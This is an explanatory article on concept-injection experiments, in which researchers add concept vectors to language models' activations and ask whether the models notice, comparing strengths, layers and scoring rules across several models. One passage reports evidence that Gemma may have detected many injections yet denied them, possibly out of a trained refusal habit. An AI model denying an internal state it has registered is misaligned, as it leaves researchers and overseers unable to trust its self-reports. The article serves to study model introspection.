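# Injection strength and language models' detection of implanted concepts

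## Planting a concept in a model and asking whether it notices

Concept injection is an experimental technique for testing whether a language model can report on its own internal states. A researcher adds a pattern representing a concept, such as "bread", to the model's internal activity without changing the text it reads, then asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. Because language models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing what goes on in their heads, a model can produce a fluent account of its "thoughts" whether or not the account matches anything inside it. Researchers cannot tell from conversation alone whether the account is accurate, but if they have injected a known concept, they can check the model's answer against it.

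The procedure comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which the AI company Anthropic first published in October 2025. Other groups have since repeated it on models whose weights are public, often with small changes to the procedure. These changes matter a good deal when comparing results between studies.

### Layers, the residual stream and logits

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as having an attention component, which moves information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Both read from the vector at a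 given position and add their results back into it. The running total, called the residual stream, is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities, picks the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

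The residual stream is easy to tamper with because it works by addition. If a researcher adds a vector at some layer, the later layers read the sum, which doesn't show which part came from outside. Elhage and colleagues note that added information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it, and attention can carry it forward to later tokens. The numbers in the stream at a given layer and position are the model's activations there. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google on which two groups have run the experiment in detail, has 62 layers and a residual stream of 5,376 numbers at each position.

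### Making a concept vector and injecting it

To find a vector that stands for a word, Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about {word}" and recorded the activations at one layer on the last token before the reply, the point where the model is about to start talking about the subject. He did the same for 100 other words, averaged the results and subtracted the average. Whatever the prompts have in common, such as the form of the request and the readiness to answer it, largely cancels. What remains is the concept vector:

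v(bread) = h(bread) − average of h over the baseline words

Here h is the activation vector. The main experiments used 50 concept vectors for words such as dust, secrecy, algorithms, milk and bread. The appendix to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* lists all 50 words. For a few illustrative examples, Lindsey instead subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for a matched prompt. Subtracting a control prompt's activations from those for a prompt in capital letters gave an "all caps" vector, which Claude Opus 4.1 described as related to loudness or shouting.

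The claim that a vector represents its word is partly an assumption. The evidence is that adding enough of the vector steers the model's output toward the word. But Lindsey grants that the vector may also carry other meanings for the model, so when a model answers "yes" and then names the wrong concept, the vector may be part of the reason.

In the conversation that follows, the user introduces himself as an interpretability researcher, somebody who studies the internals of neural networks, and explains that he can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind. He says that half of the trials will contain a thought about a specific word and the other half will be controls. The model's reply, "Ok", is scripted. The user then begins Trial 1 by asking "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what the thought is about.

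The injection starts on the blank line just before "Trial 1" and continues through the question and every token of the reply. At each of these positions the researcher replaces the activation at the chosen layer as follows:

h ← h + α · v

The multiplier α is the injection strength. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and injected each vector into the layer he took it from. The injection alters the model's activations only while it answers, after it has read the explanation.

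The injected concept influences every word of the reply as it is written, so it is not very surprising when the concept appears there. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which traced the behavior inside open models, gives the example of a "bread" direction added to a late layer, which the model can simply output as the word. The reply "yes, I detect an injected thought" is harder to explain. The bread vector contains nothing obvious about having been injected, so some part of the model has to detect that its internal state does not fit the conversation and turn that into an answer.

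### Grading the answers

Lindsey sampled 50 replies for each combination of model, layer and strength, and used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to grade them. A reply passed if it was coherent, answered yes, named the right concept or a closely related one, and did not name the concept before saying yes. The last condition excludes answers like one that Opus 4.1 gave under the "amphitheaters" vector. It denied having any injected thought, said that its mental state felt like its typical amphitheaters, and then corrected itself. A model that does this may have identified the concept from its own output.

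A pass therefore requires a model to do several things, which later studies mostly score separately. The measures below are the ones in general use, and they follow the definitions of Macar and colleagues, with the miss rate added.

| Measure | What the model does | Share of which trials |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Reports an injected thought | Trials with an injection |
| Miss rate | Denies that there was one | Trials with an injection |
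| False-alarm rate | Reports an injected thought | Control trials, with no injection |
| Joint rate | Reports an injected thought and names it correctly | Trials with an injection |
| Forced identification rate | Names the concept after the researchers have written the opening "yes" for it | Trials with an injection |

Identification means naming the concept correctly. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, observe that Lindsey took no stand on whether identification and detection use the same mechanism, and they examine the two separately. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, ran the experiment on six models that take images as well as text. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, reported an injection in 61% of the trials that had one and in none of the 151 that did not, but it gave the exact word in only 3.3% of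 the injection trials. The joint rate therefore makes this model look almost unable to notice injections, even though its detection rate is rather good.

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) points out that a model that always reports a change detects every injection but discriminates no better than chance.

A miss is a false denial, in which the model says that nothing is there when something is. Very strong injections produce another kind of failure, derailment, in which the reply is garbled, wanders off the question or is completely dominated by the concept. Lindsey, like Macar and colleagues, counts an incoherent reply as a failure to detect, whatever it seems to assert. Subtracting their detection rates from 100% therefore gives the misses and derailments combined. Finding where the wrong reports fall requires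 separating the two, because a derailed model has made no report at all, true or false.

### The founding result

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine production models that Lindsey tested, passed about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. That layer was about two thirds of the way through the model, and strengths of 2 and 4 worked about equally well. In 100 control trials, none of the production models reported an injected thought.

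The model thus usually failed on injection trials, as Lindsey himself stresses. The result drew attention because the model never claimed an injected thought on control trials. When it did claim one on an injection trial and named it correctly, it could hardly have been guessing, since it would have had to guess that this was an injection trial and then pick the right word out of the whole dictionary.

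The samples are small, though. With 50 trials per setting, 20% is about ten passes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The 20% is also the best result from a sweep over many layers and four strengths, which biases it upward somewhat. However, a rerun on Opus 4.1 with a slightly different closing question gave 18% of 50 trials, and the same model passed at least some of the time in every category of concept that Lindsey tried, from famous people to verbs.

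The headline figure for Opus is a joint rate, counting only trials in which the model both detected the injection and named the concept correctly. Macar and colleagues report that Gemma-3-27B detected injections in 38.2% of trials, averaged over 500 concepts, but this figure counts detection whether or not the model named the concept correctly. Only about 47% to 66% of those detections came with the right name, depending on how detectable the concept was. Gemma's joint rate is therefore roughly 18% to 25%, about level with that of Opus.

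### What would make the report introspective

Lindsey calls a self-report introspective only if it meets four criteria. It must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The causal path must be internal and must not run through words the model has already produced. Finally, the report must rest on what he calls a metacognitive representation, meaning that the model must represent the fact that it is in the state, in addition to being in it.

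The procedure covers the first three fairly directly. The researcher knows the injected word, so he can check the concept the model names against it, and he can compare trials with and without the injection. Requiring the "yes" to come before the word excludes models that infer the concept from their own output.

The fourth is the hard one, and it is the reason for asking a yes-or-no question. Suppose one asked the model what it was thinking about while pushing it toward the word "love". It might begin "I am thinking about", as anyone would, and the push would then supply "love". The answer would be true, but the model would have recognized nothing until it had produced the word. Asking *whether* there is an injected thought prevents this, because the concept "love" does not itself supply a "yes" or "no". Lindsey counts this as indirect evidence only and says that he has not demonstrated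 metacognitive representations. The pass rate by itself also does not exclude the possibility that an injection nudges a model toward "yes" for some reason unrelated to noticing it.

### What the strength number measures

Strength is a multiplier, and different papers multiply different things. On Lindsey's scale, the raw one, α multiplies the concept vector as he recorded it. If ‖v‖ is the norm, or length, of that vector, the injection has length α‖v‖. A raw strength of 1 adds exactly the recorded difference between being about to discuss bread and being about to discuss an average noun. On a relative scale the researcher first shrinks the concept vector to length 1 and then stretches it to a chosen fraction of the activation already in place:

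h ← h + α · ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

A relative strength of 0.2 thus adds a vector one fifth as long as the activation it joins.

In Gemma-3-27B, the best injection strengths from two studies differ by a factor of between 1.6 and 1.8, although the reported numbers differ by a factor of twenty because they are on different scales. Macar and colleagues obtained their highest joint rate at layer 37 with a raw strength of 4, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did best at the same layer with a relative strength of 0.2. At that layer, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues measured an activation norm of 51,617 and a mean concept-vector norm of 4,064. With these norms, a raw strength of 4 adds a vector about 16,300 long, which is 0.31 of the activation norm. A relative strength of 0.2 adds one about 10,300 long, equivalent to a raw strength of about 2.5. Macar and colleagues' own vectors were longer, 4,664 on average,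 which would put their setting nearer 0.36 on the relative scale. Some of the remaining difference may come from the choice of test values, since a relative strength of 0.2 falls between 2 and 4 on the raw scale, and Macar and colleagues tried 1, 2, 4 and 8 when they compared Gemma's report rates across strengths.

The conversion holds for only one layer. In Gemma-3-27B, the raw norms of concept vectors grow about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41, while the activations grow about threefold. The first three columns below are measurements by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, and the last is calculated from them.

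| Layer | Activation norm | Mean concept-vector norm | Raw strength 4 as a share of the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 16,343 | 289 | 7% |
| 29 | 47,856 | 1,242 | 10% |
| 33 | 45,314 | 2,394 | 21% |
| 37 | 51,617 | 4,064 | 31% |
| 41 | 51,138 | 5,784 | 45% |

If a researcher keeps the raw strength α at 4 but moves the injection from layer 21 to layer 41, the injection becomes more than six times larger relative to the activations it disturbs. Any change in the detection rate could then come from depth, dose, or both. The same raw strength also gives different concepts different doses, since the norms that Macar and colleagues measured at layer 37 had a standard deviation of 982.

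For these reasons, several groups have moved to relative units. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), an audit of steering experiments across model families, argues for expressing injection strength as a fraction of the activation norm, because this norm grows with model size and raw coefficients are therefore not comparable between small and large models. But Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, scale the concept vector to length 1 and multiply it by a plain coefficient, which removes differences in length between concept vectors but doesn't account for the size of the activation.

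*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) studies localization, in which the model has to say which of nine sentences the researchers altered. It also reports results at strength 4, but here 4 means four times the typical length of an activation. Relative to the activation, this is more than ten times the strength 4 that Macar and colleagues used on Gemma.

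Relative units do not make models comparable either. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, another of the six models that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested, did best at a relative strength of 1.3, while Gemma did best at 0.2. They attribute the difference to Gemma's residual stream, where a few dimensions take on very large values and inflate the norm, so even a small fraction of the norm is a strong injection. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, deal with this by calibrating layer and strength separately for each model, on trials kept out of the final test. This is a sensible way to give every model a fair chance, but the resulting strength does not carry over to other models.

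### Equal length, unequal effect

Two injections with the same layer, strength and units can still differ in how many tokens they cover. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues normally started theirs at the four tokens that open the model's turn. When they started it before the question, as Lindsey does, it covered about 60 more tokens. At layer 37 the detection rate fell from 44.7% to 34.7%. At layer 33 it rose from 48.7% to 52.7%, and their joint rate, which also requires that the model not claim to *see* the concept in the image, rose from 8.0% to 18.7%. The earlier start also means that the model processes the question with the concept already injected. A simple correction for the number of tokens could not account for detection rates that moved in opposite directions at two nearby layers.

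The effect of an injected vector depends on its direction as much as its length. Researchers commonly inject a random vector of the same norm as a control, to test whether a model detects the concept or merely some disturbance. Lindsey found that random vectors had to be as long as a concept vector at strength 8 before Opus 4.1 detected any of them, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. The model might be especially sensitive to meaningful concepts. Ferrara suggests instead that a random vector does less damage than a concept vector of equal length, because in a space of thousands of dimensions it lies almost at right angles to the directions the model uses. On this reading, matching the norms makes the concept vector look more distinctive than it is.

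Ferrara's alternative is impact matching, in which the researcher adjusts the random vector until it has the same downstream effect on the model as the concept vector before comparing the reports. This comparison is fairer but laborious, because the researcher must calibrate the vector at every injection site. In Ferrara's own study of eight open models, the matching succeeded for one and overshot for a second, and the other six received random vectors of fixed length. Rubin and colleagues similarly warn that equal relative strength may not cause equal disruption at different stages of a model's training. Strength is therefore a reliable scale for a given model, layer, concept and span of tokens, but only a rough guide for comparisons across them.

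Within those limits, one can define a detection threshold as the strength at which the detection rate reaches half of its highest value. According to one principle about the limits of self-knowledge, a person knows that a condition holds only if it also holds in all sufficiently similar cases. This suggests that wrong reports might cluster near the threshold.

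## How reports change as the injection gets stronger

As an injection gets stronger, the share of trials in which a model reports it rises and then falls. Weak injections mostly produce denials, moderate ones produce reports some of the time, and strong ones disturb the model so much that it stops giving a proper answer. The strengths at which this happens depend on the model, the wording of the question, and how researchers count answers that make no sense.

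### From zero to a weak injection

At strength zero, ordinary chat models raise almost no false alarms. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* repeats Lindsey's experiment on two very large open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen raised no false alarms in 30 control trials and Llama none in 50, although with so few trials the true rates could be as high as 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama. The vision-language experiments of Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues give a more precise estimate, with three false alarms in 972 trials on Gemma-3-27B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports a false-alarm rate of 0% for the same model, but only for conversations numbered "Trial 1" to "Trial 10". Some other trial numbers caused false reports without any injection, and "Trial 30" reliably led Gemma to report a thought about apples.

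The clearest published rise is also in Gemma, at layer 37. Using their standard set of 500 concepts, Macar and colleagues measured a detection rate of 10.8% at raw strength 2 and 38.2% at raw strength 4. The joint rate was 4.6% at strength 2 and roughly 18% to 25% at strength 4. They also tested strengths 1 and 8 but published those results only as a graph.

The effect of strength can distinguish models that have similar detection rates. Macar and colleagues also tested the base version of Gemma, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained further to act as an assistant. At strengths up to 4, it answered yes in 39.5% to 41.7% of injection trials, slightly more often than the finished model did at its best setting. But it also answered yes in 42.3% of control trials, and strength made almost no difference to its answers.

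Other models need a larger multiplier or respond less at the same one. At strengths 3 to 6, Llama's detection rate stayed below 25% even at its best layer. Macar and colleagues also tested published intermediate training stages of OLMo-3.1-32B, a fully open model. At the first stage where the model could tell trials with an injection from trials without one, its detection rate at strength 4 was only about 10 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that Gemma usually missed injections at a relative strength of 0.1, which by their measurements equals a raw strength of about 1.3 at layer 37.

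When a model denies a weak injection, the injection may simply have been too weak to detect, in which case the denial is not a failure. Lindsey grants this possibility but points out that some concepts go unreported at strengths that are sufficient for others. An experiment by Macar and colleagues also suggests that weakness does not explain every denial. When they removed from Gemma's activations the direction associated with refusing harmful requests, the detection rate at strength 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The change may have made the model more sensitive, but a simpler explanation is that the unmodified model had detected many of these injections and denied them anyway.

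Sometimes a denial contains the injected concept. Under the "ocean" vector, Claude Opus 4.1 answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Gemma never reported the "irony" vector in 100 trials, but in one of its denials it compared itself to a character in a philosophical joke. The ocean and irony injections were evidently strong enough to affect what the models wrote. Gemma also never reported the "silk" vector, and the denial that Macar and colleagues show for it has no trace of silk. Lindsey counts denials that contain the concept as clear failures, though he allows that the model may have noticed something and that a trained habit of refusal may have covered it up.

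### The strengths at which models report most

Strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well for Opus 4.1 overall, but the best strength varied by concept. With the "constellations" vector at strength 2, the model reported detecting an injected thought and named constellations, mentioning Orion and the Big Dipper. With the "secrecy" vector at the same strength, its report was less certain. It suggested concealment or privacy, then added that this might be only its own reflection on the task.

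Lindsey doubled the strength at each step, so his sweep cannot show whether the peak is at 2, at 4 or somewhere between. It does show that the usable range for Opus 4.1 spans at least a factor of two. He ran these experiments before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the newest closed model in his results is Opus 4.1.

The range also depends on the kind of vector. Random vectors needed a much higher strength. But when Lindsey subtracted concept vectors at the right strength, which he gives as 4, instead of adding them, Opus 4.1 reported injections about as often as with ordinary concept vectors.

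Lederman and Mahowald tested far more concepts, 821. They injected them into Qwen at strengths 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5 and 6 in 15 layers, for 61,575 trials, and into Llama at nine strengths from 3 to 11 in eight layers. They plot the rate for every strength but give mostly averages as numbers. Averaged over all five strengths, Qwen's detection rate ranged from 3.6% at its worst layer to 53.9% at its best. For strengths 5 and 6 combined, they report a rate of 30% to 60%. Llama's rate, averaged over strengths 7 to 10, ranged from 4.3% to 31.7%. At every layer, both models named the right concept in fewer than 15% of their coherent answers.

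They chose strengths 7 to 10 for Llama by a rule that in effect defines the usable range. To qualify, a strength had to produce a detection rate of at least 25% at the best layer and coherent answers in at least 5% of trials at every layer. Strengths 3 to 6 did not meet the detection threshold. At strength 11, the model's answers were almost entirely incoherent in the late layers. Since 5% of 821 trials is only about 41 answers, some of the rates for individual layers and strengths may rest on a few dozen answers.

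The table collects the published rates. The Opus figure is a joint rate, and the Qwen and Llama figures leave out incoherent answers.

| Model | Strength | Share of trials with a report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, text only, layer 37 | Raw 2 | 10.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B, text only, layer 37 | Raw 4 | 38.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B, gray image, layer 37 | Relative 0.1 | Low; most injections missed |
| Gemma-3-27B, gray image, layer 37 | Relative 0.2 | 44.7% |
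| Claude Opus 4.1, best layer | Raw 2 or 4 | About 20%, correctly named |
| Qwen3-235B | Raw 3.5 to 6, averaged | 3.6% to 53.9%, depending on layer |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Raw 3 to 6 | Below 25% at the best layer |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Raw 7 to 10, averaged | 4.3% to 31.7%, depending on layer |

Many researchers search for the best strength without tracing the whole curve. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* describes a search with 1,000 injection trials for each combination of layer and strength. When settings tie, the researchers choose the weaker injection, which makes derailment less likely.

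*Introspection or entropy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests models from five families at seven depths and five strengths between 3.5 and 6.0. If these are raw strengths, the range starts close to the best setting Macar and colleagues found for Gemma. Testing at these strengths can find a model's best score, but it would miss most of Gemma's rise from 10.8% to 38.2%.

### The same dose above and below the threshold

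Two of the Gemma detection rates differ about fourfold, although the injection strengths were almost the same. Macar and colleagues obtained 10.8% at a raw strength of 2, which is about 0.18 on the relative scale. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues obtained 44.7% at a relative strength of 0.20.

The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the gap. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used 150 concrete things that one can picture, while the 500 concepts include abstractions such as irony and karma. They also scaled every vector to the same relative length and began the injection only when the model started its reply. Their prompt includes an image, which is uniform gray in the basic condition, and asks for three fields: SEEN (the main object in the image), INJECTED (yes or no), and THOUGHT (the injected concept). Timing accounts for only part of the gap, since starting the injection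 earlier still gave 34.7%.

The wording of the prompt can matter much more than the timing. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues kept the layer at 37, the relative strength at 0.2 and the concepts the same, and changed only the text around the question:

| Prompt | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 44.7% |
| Standard prompt plus a statement that most trials are controls | 26.0% |
| INJECTED requested before SEEN | 0% |
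| Lindsey's introduction, adapted to mention the image | 0% |

A fifth wording raised the rate to 80%, but with that prompt Gemma also reported injected thoughts on 93% of ordinary pictures with no injection, so the 80% figure does not measure detection.

The order of the fields had a surprisingly large effect. When INJECTED comes first, the model has written fewer words under the injection before it answers, but this doesn't seem to explain the effect. The rate of correct reports stayed at 0.7% when the model had to write 2, 6 or 11 tokens before answering, with the injection running throughout.

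The image shown to the model also affects detection. When the image showed an unrelated object instead of plain gray, the detection rate at layer 37 fell from 44.7% to 15.3%. The rate of clean reports, in which the model says yes, names the right thought and does not claim to see it, fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. Real photographs similarly cut detection from 47.2% to 12.0% on a smaller set of 36 concepts. The effect varied with the model and the injection layer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older and smaller vision-language model, a visible object raised the rate of clean reports from 6.7% to 16.0%. In Gemma, the drop in detection largely disappeared when the injection was made four layers earlier.

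A detection threshold depends on the prompt and context as well as on the model, layer and concept. Researchers who compare thresholds between two models have to use the same prompt wording, which may still suit one model better than the other.

### When the injection is too strong

Lindsey writes that at high strengths, models begin to show "brain damage" and become consumed by the concept instead of noticing it. This takes several forms, the simplest of which is incoherent text. Macar and colleagues told their grader model to reject such answers, giving "violent crash violent violent violent" as an example.

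Before the text breaks down, the concept may take over the reply. Under a strong "dust" vector, Opus 4.1 wrote as though it were looking at some: "There's a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust." Under "vegetables" it lost track of what it was and wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Under "poetry" it ignored the question and described poetry as a living breath. At strength 2 the same model had reported the dust and poetry vectors and named them correctly, so a vector that produces an accurate report at one strength can prevent any report at a higher one.

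The breakdown also occurs when the question is not about injected thoughts. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At high enough strengths, though not at strength 2, Opus 4.1 gave incoherent replies that were neither yes nor no. Its replies also mentioned the injected concept more often as the strength rose.

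When the prompt demands a fixed format, that format can be the first thing to fail under a strong injection. In the three-field task, Gemma sometimes stopped following the format at relative strengths of 0.4 and above. The best setting of Macar and colleagues, who let the model answer freely, converts to about 0.36 on the same scale. A strict format may therefore start to fail at about the strength that produces the most reports in free conversation. If so, part of a model's apparent upper limit comes from the task.

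The number of tokens covered also matters. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues started the injection about 60 tokens earlier, random vectors at a relative strength of 0.2 left at most 2% of Gemma's answers well formed. With concept vectors at the same relative strength, applied over the same tokens, Gemma still reported and named the concept in 28% of trials. This counts against Ferrara's suggestion that a random vector does less damage than a concept vector of equal length, at least for Gemma under a long injection.

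#### Injected concepts reported as seen

A vision-language model can go wrong in another way, by reporting the injected concept as something in the picture. On a plain gray image, the share of injected concepts that Gemma entered under SEEN rose steadily with strength at layer 37:

| Relative strength | Injected concept reported as visible |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 22.7% |
| 0.4 | 51% |

These answers are fluent and follow the format, so a filter for incoherent text would not catch them. The model produces the right concept but attributes it to the wrong source. Psychologists call the ability to tell such sources apart reality monitoring, and here it declines as the injection gets stronger.

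The prompt affects this error too. The standard prompt includes a sentence saying that an injected thought is separate from the image. Removing that sentence raised the share reported as visible at strength 0.2 from 23% to 65%, and lowered clean reports from 34.7% to 10.0%. Gemma's judgment of the source evidently does not depend on its internal state alone.

The same thing happens when the prompt doesn't mention thoughts. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked Gemma for one-sentence captions of 108 photographs while injecting the concept of an object that was not in the picture. Without an injection, no caption mentioned the object. With an injection during the reply, 5% of captions mentioned it at relative strength 0.2, the strength that gave the best thought reports, and 42% did at 0.4.

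Injecting a concept at the image's own tokens produced even more errors of this kind. The researchers made these vectors from the model's activations on pictures, because vectors made from words did not work there. At layer 5 and relative strength 0.4, Gemma reported the injected concept as visible in 62% of gray images and never reported an injection. With a weaker injection at layer 21, 87% of photograph captions included the injected object even though it was absent from the photograph. In one example, the model described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra.

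Random vectors added at the image tokens led Gemma to report an injected thought in up to 46% of trials. But when the added content resembled the normal result of looking at something, Gemma usually treated it as something it had seen. In these misses, the injection was strong enough to have an obvious effect on the answer, yet the model still denied it. They would be hard to explain with a theory that expects misses only when the injection is weak.

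### How incoherent answers change the curve

The detection rate also depends on whether garbled answers are counted. Suppose that in 100 trials at a high strength, 60 answers are garbled, 20 are "yes" and 20 are "no". The detection rate is then 20% of all trials but 50% of coherent answers.

Both figures are correct, but one can rise with injection strength while the other falls. The example below uses invented numbers, with 100 trials at each strength. Its last row shows the case just described.

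| Strength | Garbled | Yes | No | Yes, of all trials | Yes, of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate | 10 | 36 | 54 | 36% | 40% |
| Strong | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20% | 50% |

Detection peaks at the moderate strength and then falls as a share of all trials, but it keeps rising as a share of coherent answers. Subtracting the all-trials rate from 100% counts incoherent answers as misses, so misses appear to rise again at the strong end, from 64% to 80%, even though actual denials fall from 54 to 20.

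Published studies differ on whether to count incoherent answers in the denominator. Lindsey, Macar and colleagues, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues all include them. Lederman and Mahowald exclude them, arguing that such answers are not evidence about introspection. They had a grading model sort replies into five classes and dropped three: garbled text, replies that wander off topic, and replies that bring in things not in the question. They kept flat statements that the model has no thoughts to inspect. Lindsey's grader rejects both those statements and garbled text, so "coherent" covers different answers in the two studies.

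Qwen's 53.9% and Gemma's 38.2% are therefore not comparable. Converting between a rate among coherent answers and a rate among all trials requires the share of coherent answers at the same setting. Lederman and Mahowald report 2,915 coherent trials for Qwen at layer 35 and strength 6. If that count covers all five runs of the 821 concepts, 71% of the answers were coherent, and a detection rate of 50% among them would equal about 36% of all trials.

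Leaving out the garbled answers can bias the measured detection rate, because the remaining answers are not a random sample. An injection that garbles the answer has, almost by definition, affected the model more than one that does not. The coherent answers at high strength may come disproportionately from concepts that disturb the model less, which would make detection look worse than it is, or from concepts that the model handles well, which would make it look better. Averaging the answers that remain coherent at each strength cannot distinguish these possibilities, but a researcher could check by following the same concepts from one strength to the next.

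The choice between counting all trials and counting only coherent answers also changes the detection threshold. In the invented example, half the highest rate is 18% over all trials and 25% over coherent answers. If the rates rise in a straight line between the weak and moderate strengths, the threshold is about a third of the way from weak to moderate over all trials, and halfway over coherent answers. The all-trials rate will also fall back past half its highest value as derailment takes over. Only the crossing at the lower strength is evidence of when the model begins to notice an injection.

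## How the layer and the concept shift the threshold

With the same layer, strength and question, Gemma-3-27B reports an injected thought in 97% of trials when the concept is trees and in none when it is monuments. Changing the layer can affect detection almost as much. A model therefore has a separate detection threshold for each combination of layer and concept, and most published rates are averages over many such combinations.

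### Detection rates by layer

Lindsey measured how often models both noticed an injection and named the concept. In Claude Opus 4.1, this rate peaked sharply for injections about two thirds of the way through the model. Other Claude models usually did best with injections somewhere in their second half, sometimes with a flatter peak. The layers that work well for noticing an injection do not always work well for naming the concept.

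*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* measures detection and identification separately in Gemma. The detection rate was highest for injections in the middle layers, while the forced identification rate kept rising towards the late layers. With early injections, the concepts that Gemma detected most often were not the ones it named best. The two rates were positively correlated only for injections in the middle-to-late layers. The vision-language experiments show a similar split, with Gemma detecting injections slightly more often at layer 33 than at layer 37 but giving clean reports more than four times as often at layer 37.

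Lederman and Mahowald found that the two peaks were far apart in Qwen3-235B, which has 94 layers, but at the same layer in Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126.

| Model | Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Detection | 3.6% at layer 80 | 53.9% at layer 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | Correct naming | 1.3% at layer 80 | 13.9% at layer 70 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Detection | 4.3% at layer 70 | 31.7% at layer 30 |
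| Llama 3.1 405B | Correct naming | 0.7% at layer 80 | 12.9% at layer 30 |

Qwen detected injections best when they were made about a third of the way through its layers, and named the concepts best at about three quarters. Llama did best at both tasks with injections less than a quarter of the way through. The two-thirds depth that worked best for Opus is therefore evidently not a general rule. Part of the difference may come from the measure used for Opus, since a joint rate of detection and naming favors layers where the model can name the concept.

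The late-layer figures for Qwen and Llama need some caution because coherence dips sharply around layers 65 to 75 in Qwen and 50 to 60 in Llama, so fewer answers count there. Both profiles also use raw strengths, which in Gemma amount to a larger dose at late layers, so differences between layers can partly reflect differences in dose. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues removed this problem by using relative strengths, and the layer still mattered a great deal. On 50 concepts, Gemma's rate of clean reports rose from zero at layer 21 to 16% by layer 29 and 38% at layer 37.

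None of these profiles shows the threshold. A low detection rate at a layer may mean that the threshold is higher there and a stronger injection would be detected, or that the model would report few injections at that layer at any strength.

The best layer also depends on what the researcher asks. Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus usually answered that it hadn't, but it more often answered that it had if Lindsey had injected the matching concept earlier in the conversation. The injection had the strongest effect at a layer slightly over halfway through the model. Injecting the concept two thirds of the way through, where Opus was best at reporting injected thoughts, had no such effect.

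### What an early or a late injection can do

An injection affects the answer only through the layers after it. In Gemma, an injection at layer 37 leaves 24 layers in which the model can compare the added vector with the rest of the conversation and turn the mismatch into a "yes". Much of this processing seems to happen around layer 45, so an injection near the last layer comes too late for most of it.

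A late injection can still change which word comes out. Leaving aside a final rescaling, the model scores each token t by multiplying the last activation h by a vector u belonging to that token. Adding a concept vector just before this step changes the score as follows:

new score of t = u(t) · h + α u(t) · v

If v is the bread vector, the second term is large for "bread" and roughly zero for "yes", unless the vector also points towards "yes". The model becomes more likely to write "bread", even though it has not detected anything unusual. Lindsey saw this in Opus 4.1 when he injected concepts later than the best layer. The model sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting an injected thought, or reported one only after it had written the word.

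Lederman and Mahowald tested this more directly in Qwen by stopping the injection at the end of the user's question, so that the model wrote its reply without it. The detection rate hardly changed. For injections at layers 20 to 40, stopping early also made no significant difference to how often the reply mentioned the concept, but at layers 50 to 90 the mentions fell, in many cases dramatically. At these layers, many of the mentions evidently came from the vector acting on the reply as the model wrote it, while detection depended much less on the vector's presence during the reply.

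The earliest injections do not work best in Gemma, even though they leave the most layers to process the concept. One likely reason is that the vectors come from the last token before the reply, and attention first has to carry information about the word to that position, so a vector from an early layer may contain little of the concept. Lindsey recorded and injected each vector at the same layer, so his layer results reflect, as he notes, both where the model represents concepts and how it processes them. Recording at one layer and injecting at another would help separate the two.

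### Which concepts Gemma detects

Gemma's detection rate at strength 4 averaged 38.2% but varied widely between concepts. Macar and colleagues ran 100 trials for each of the 500 concepts, and the median rate was 30.0%. Gemma detected 55 concepts in at least 90% of trials and 63 concepts in none. Chance alone would not produce this spread, because if every concept had a true rate of 38.2%, about 95% would have scored between 29% and 48%, and practically none would have scored zero. The ranking of the concepts also stayed much the same when the researchers changed the trial number in the prompt, with an average rank correlation of 0.88.

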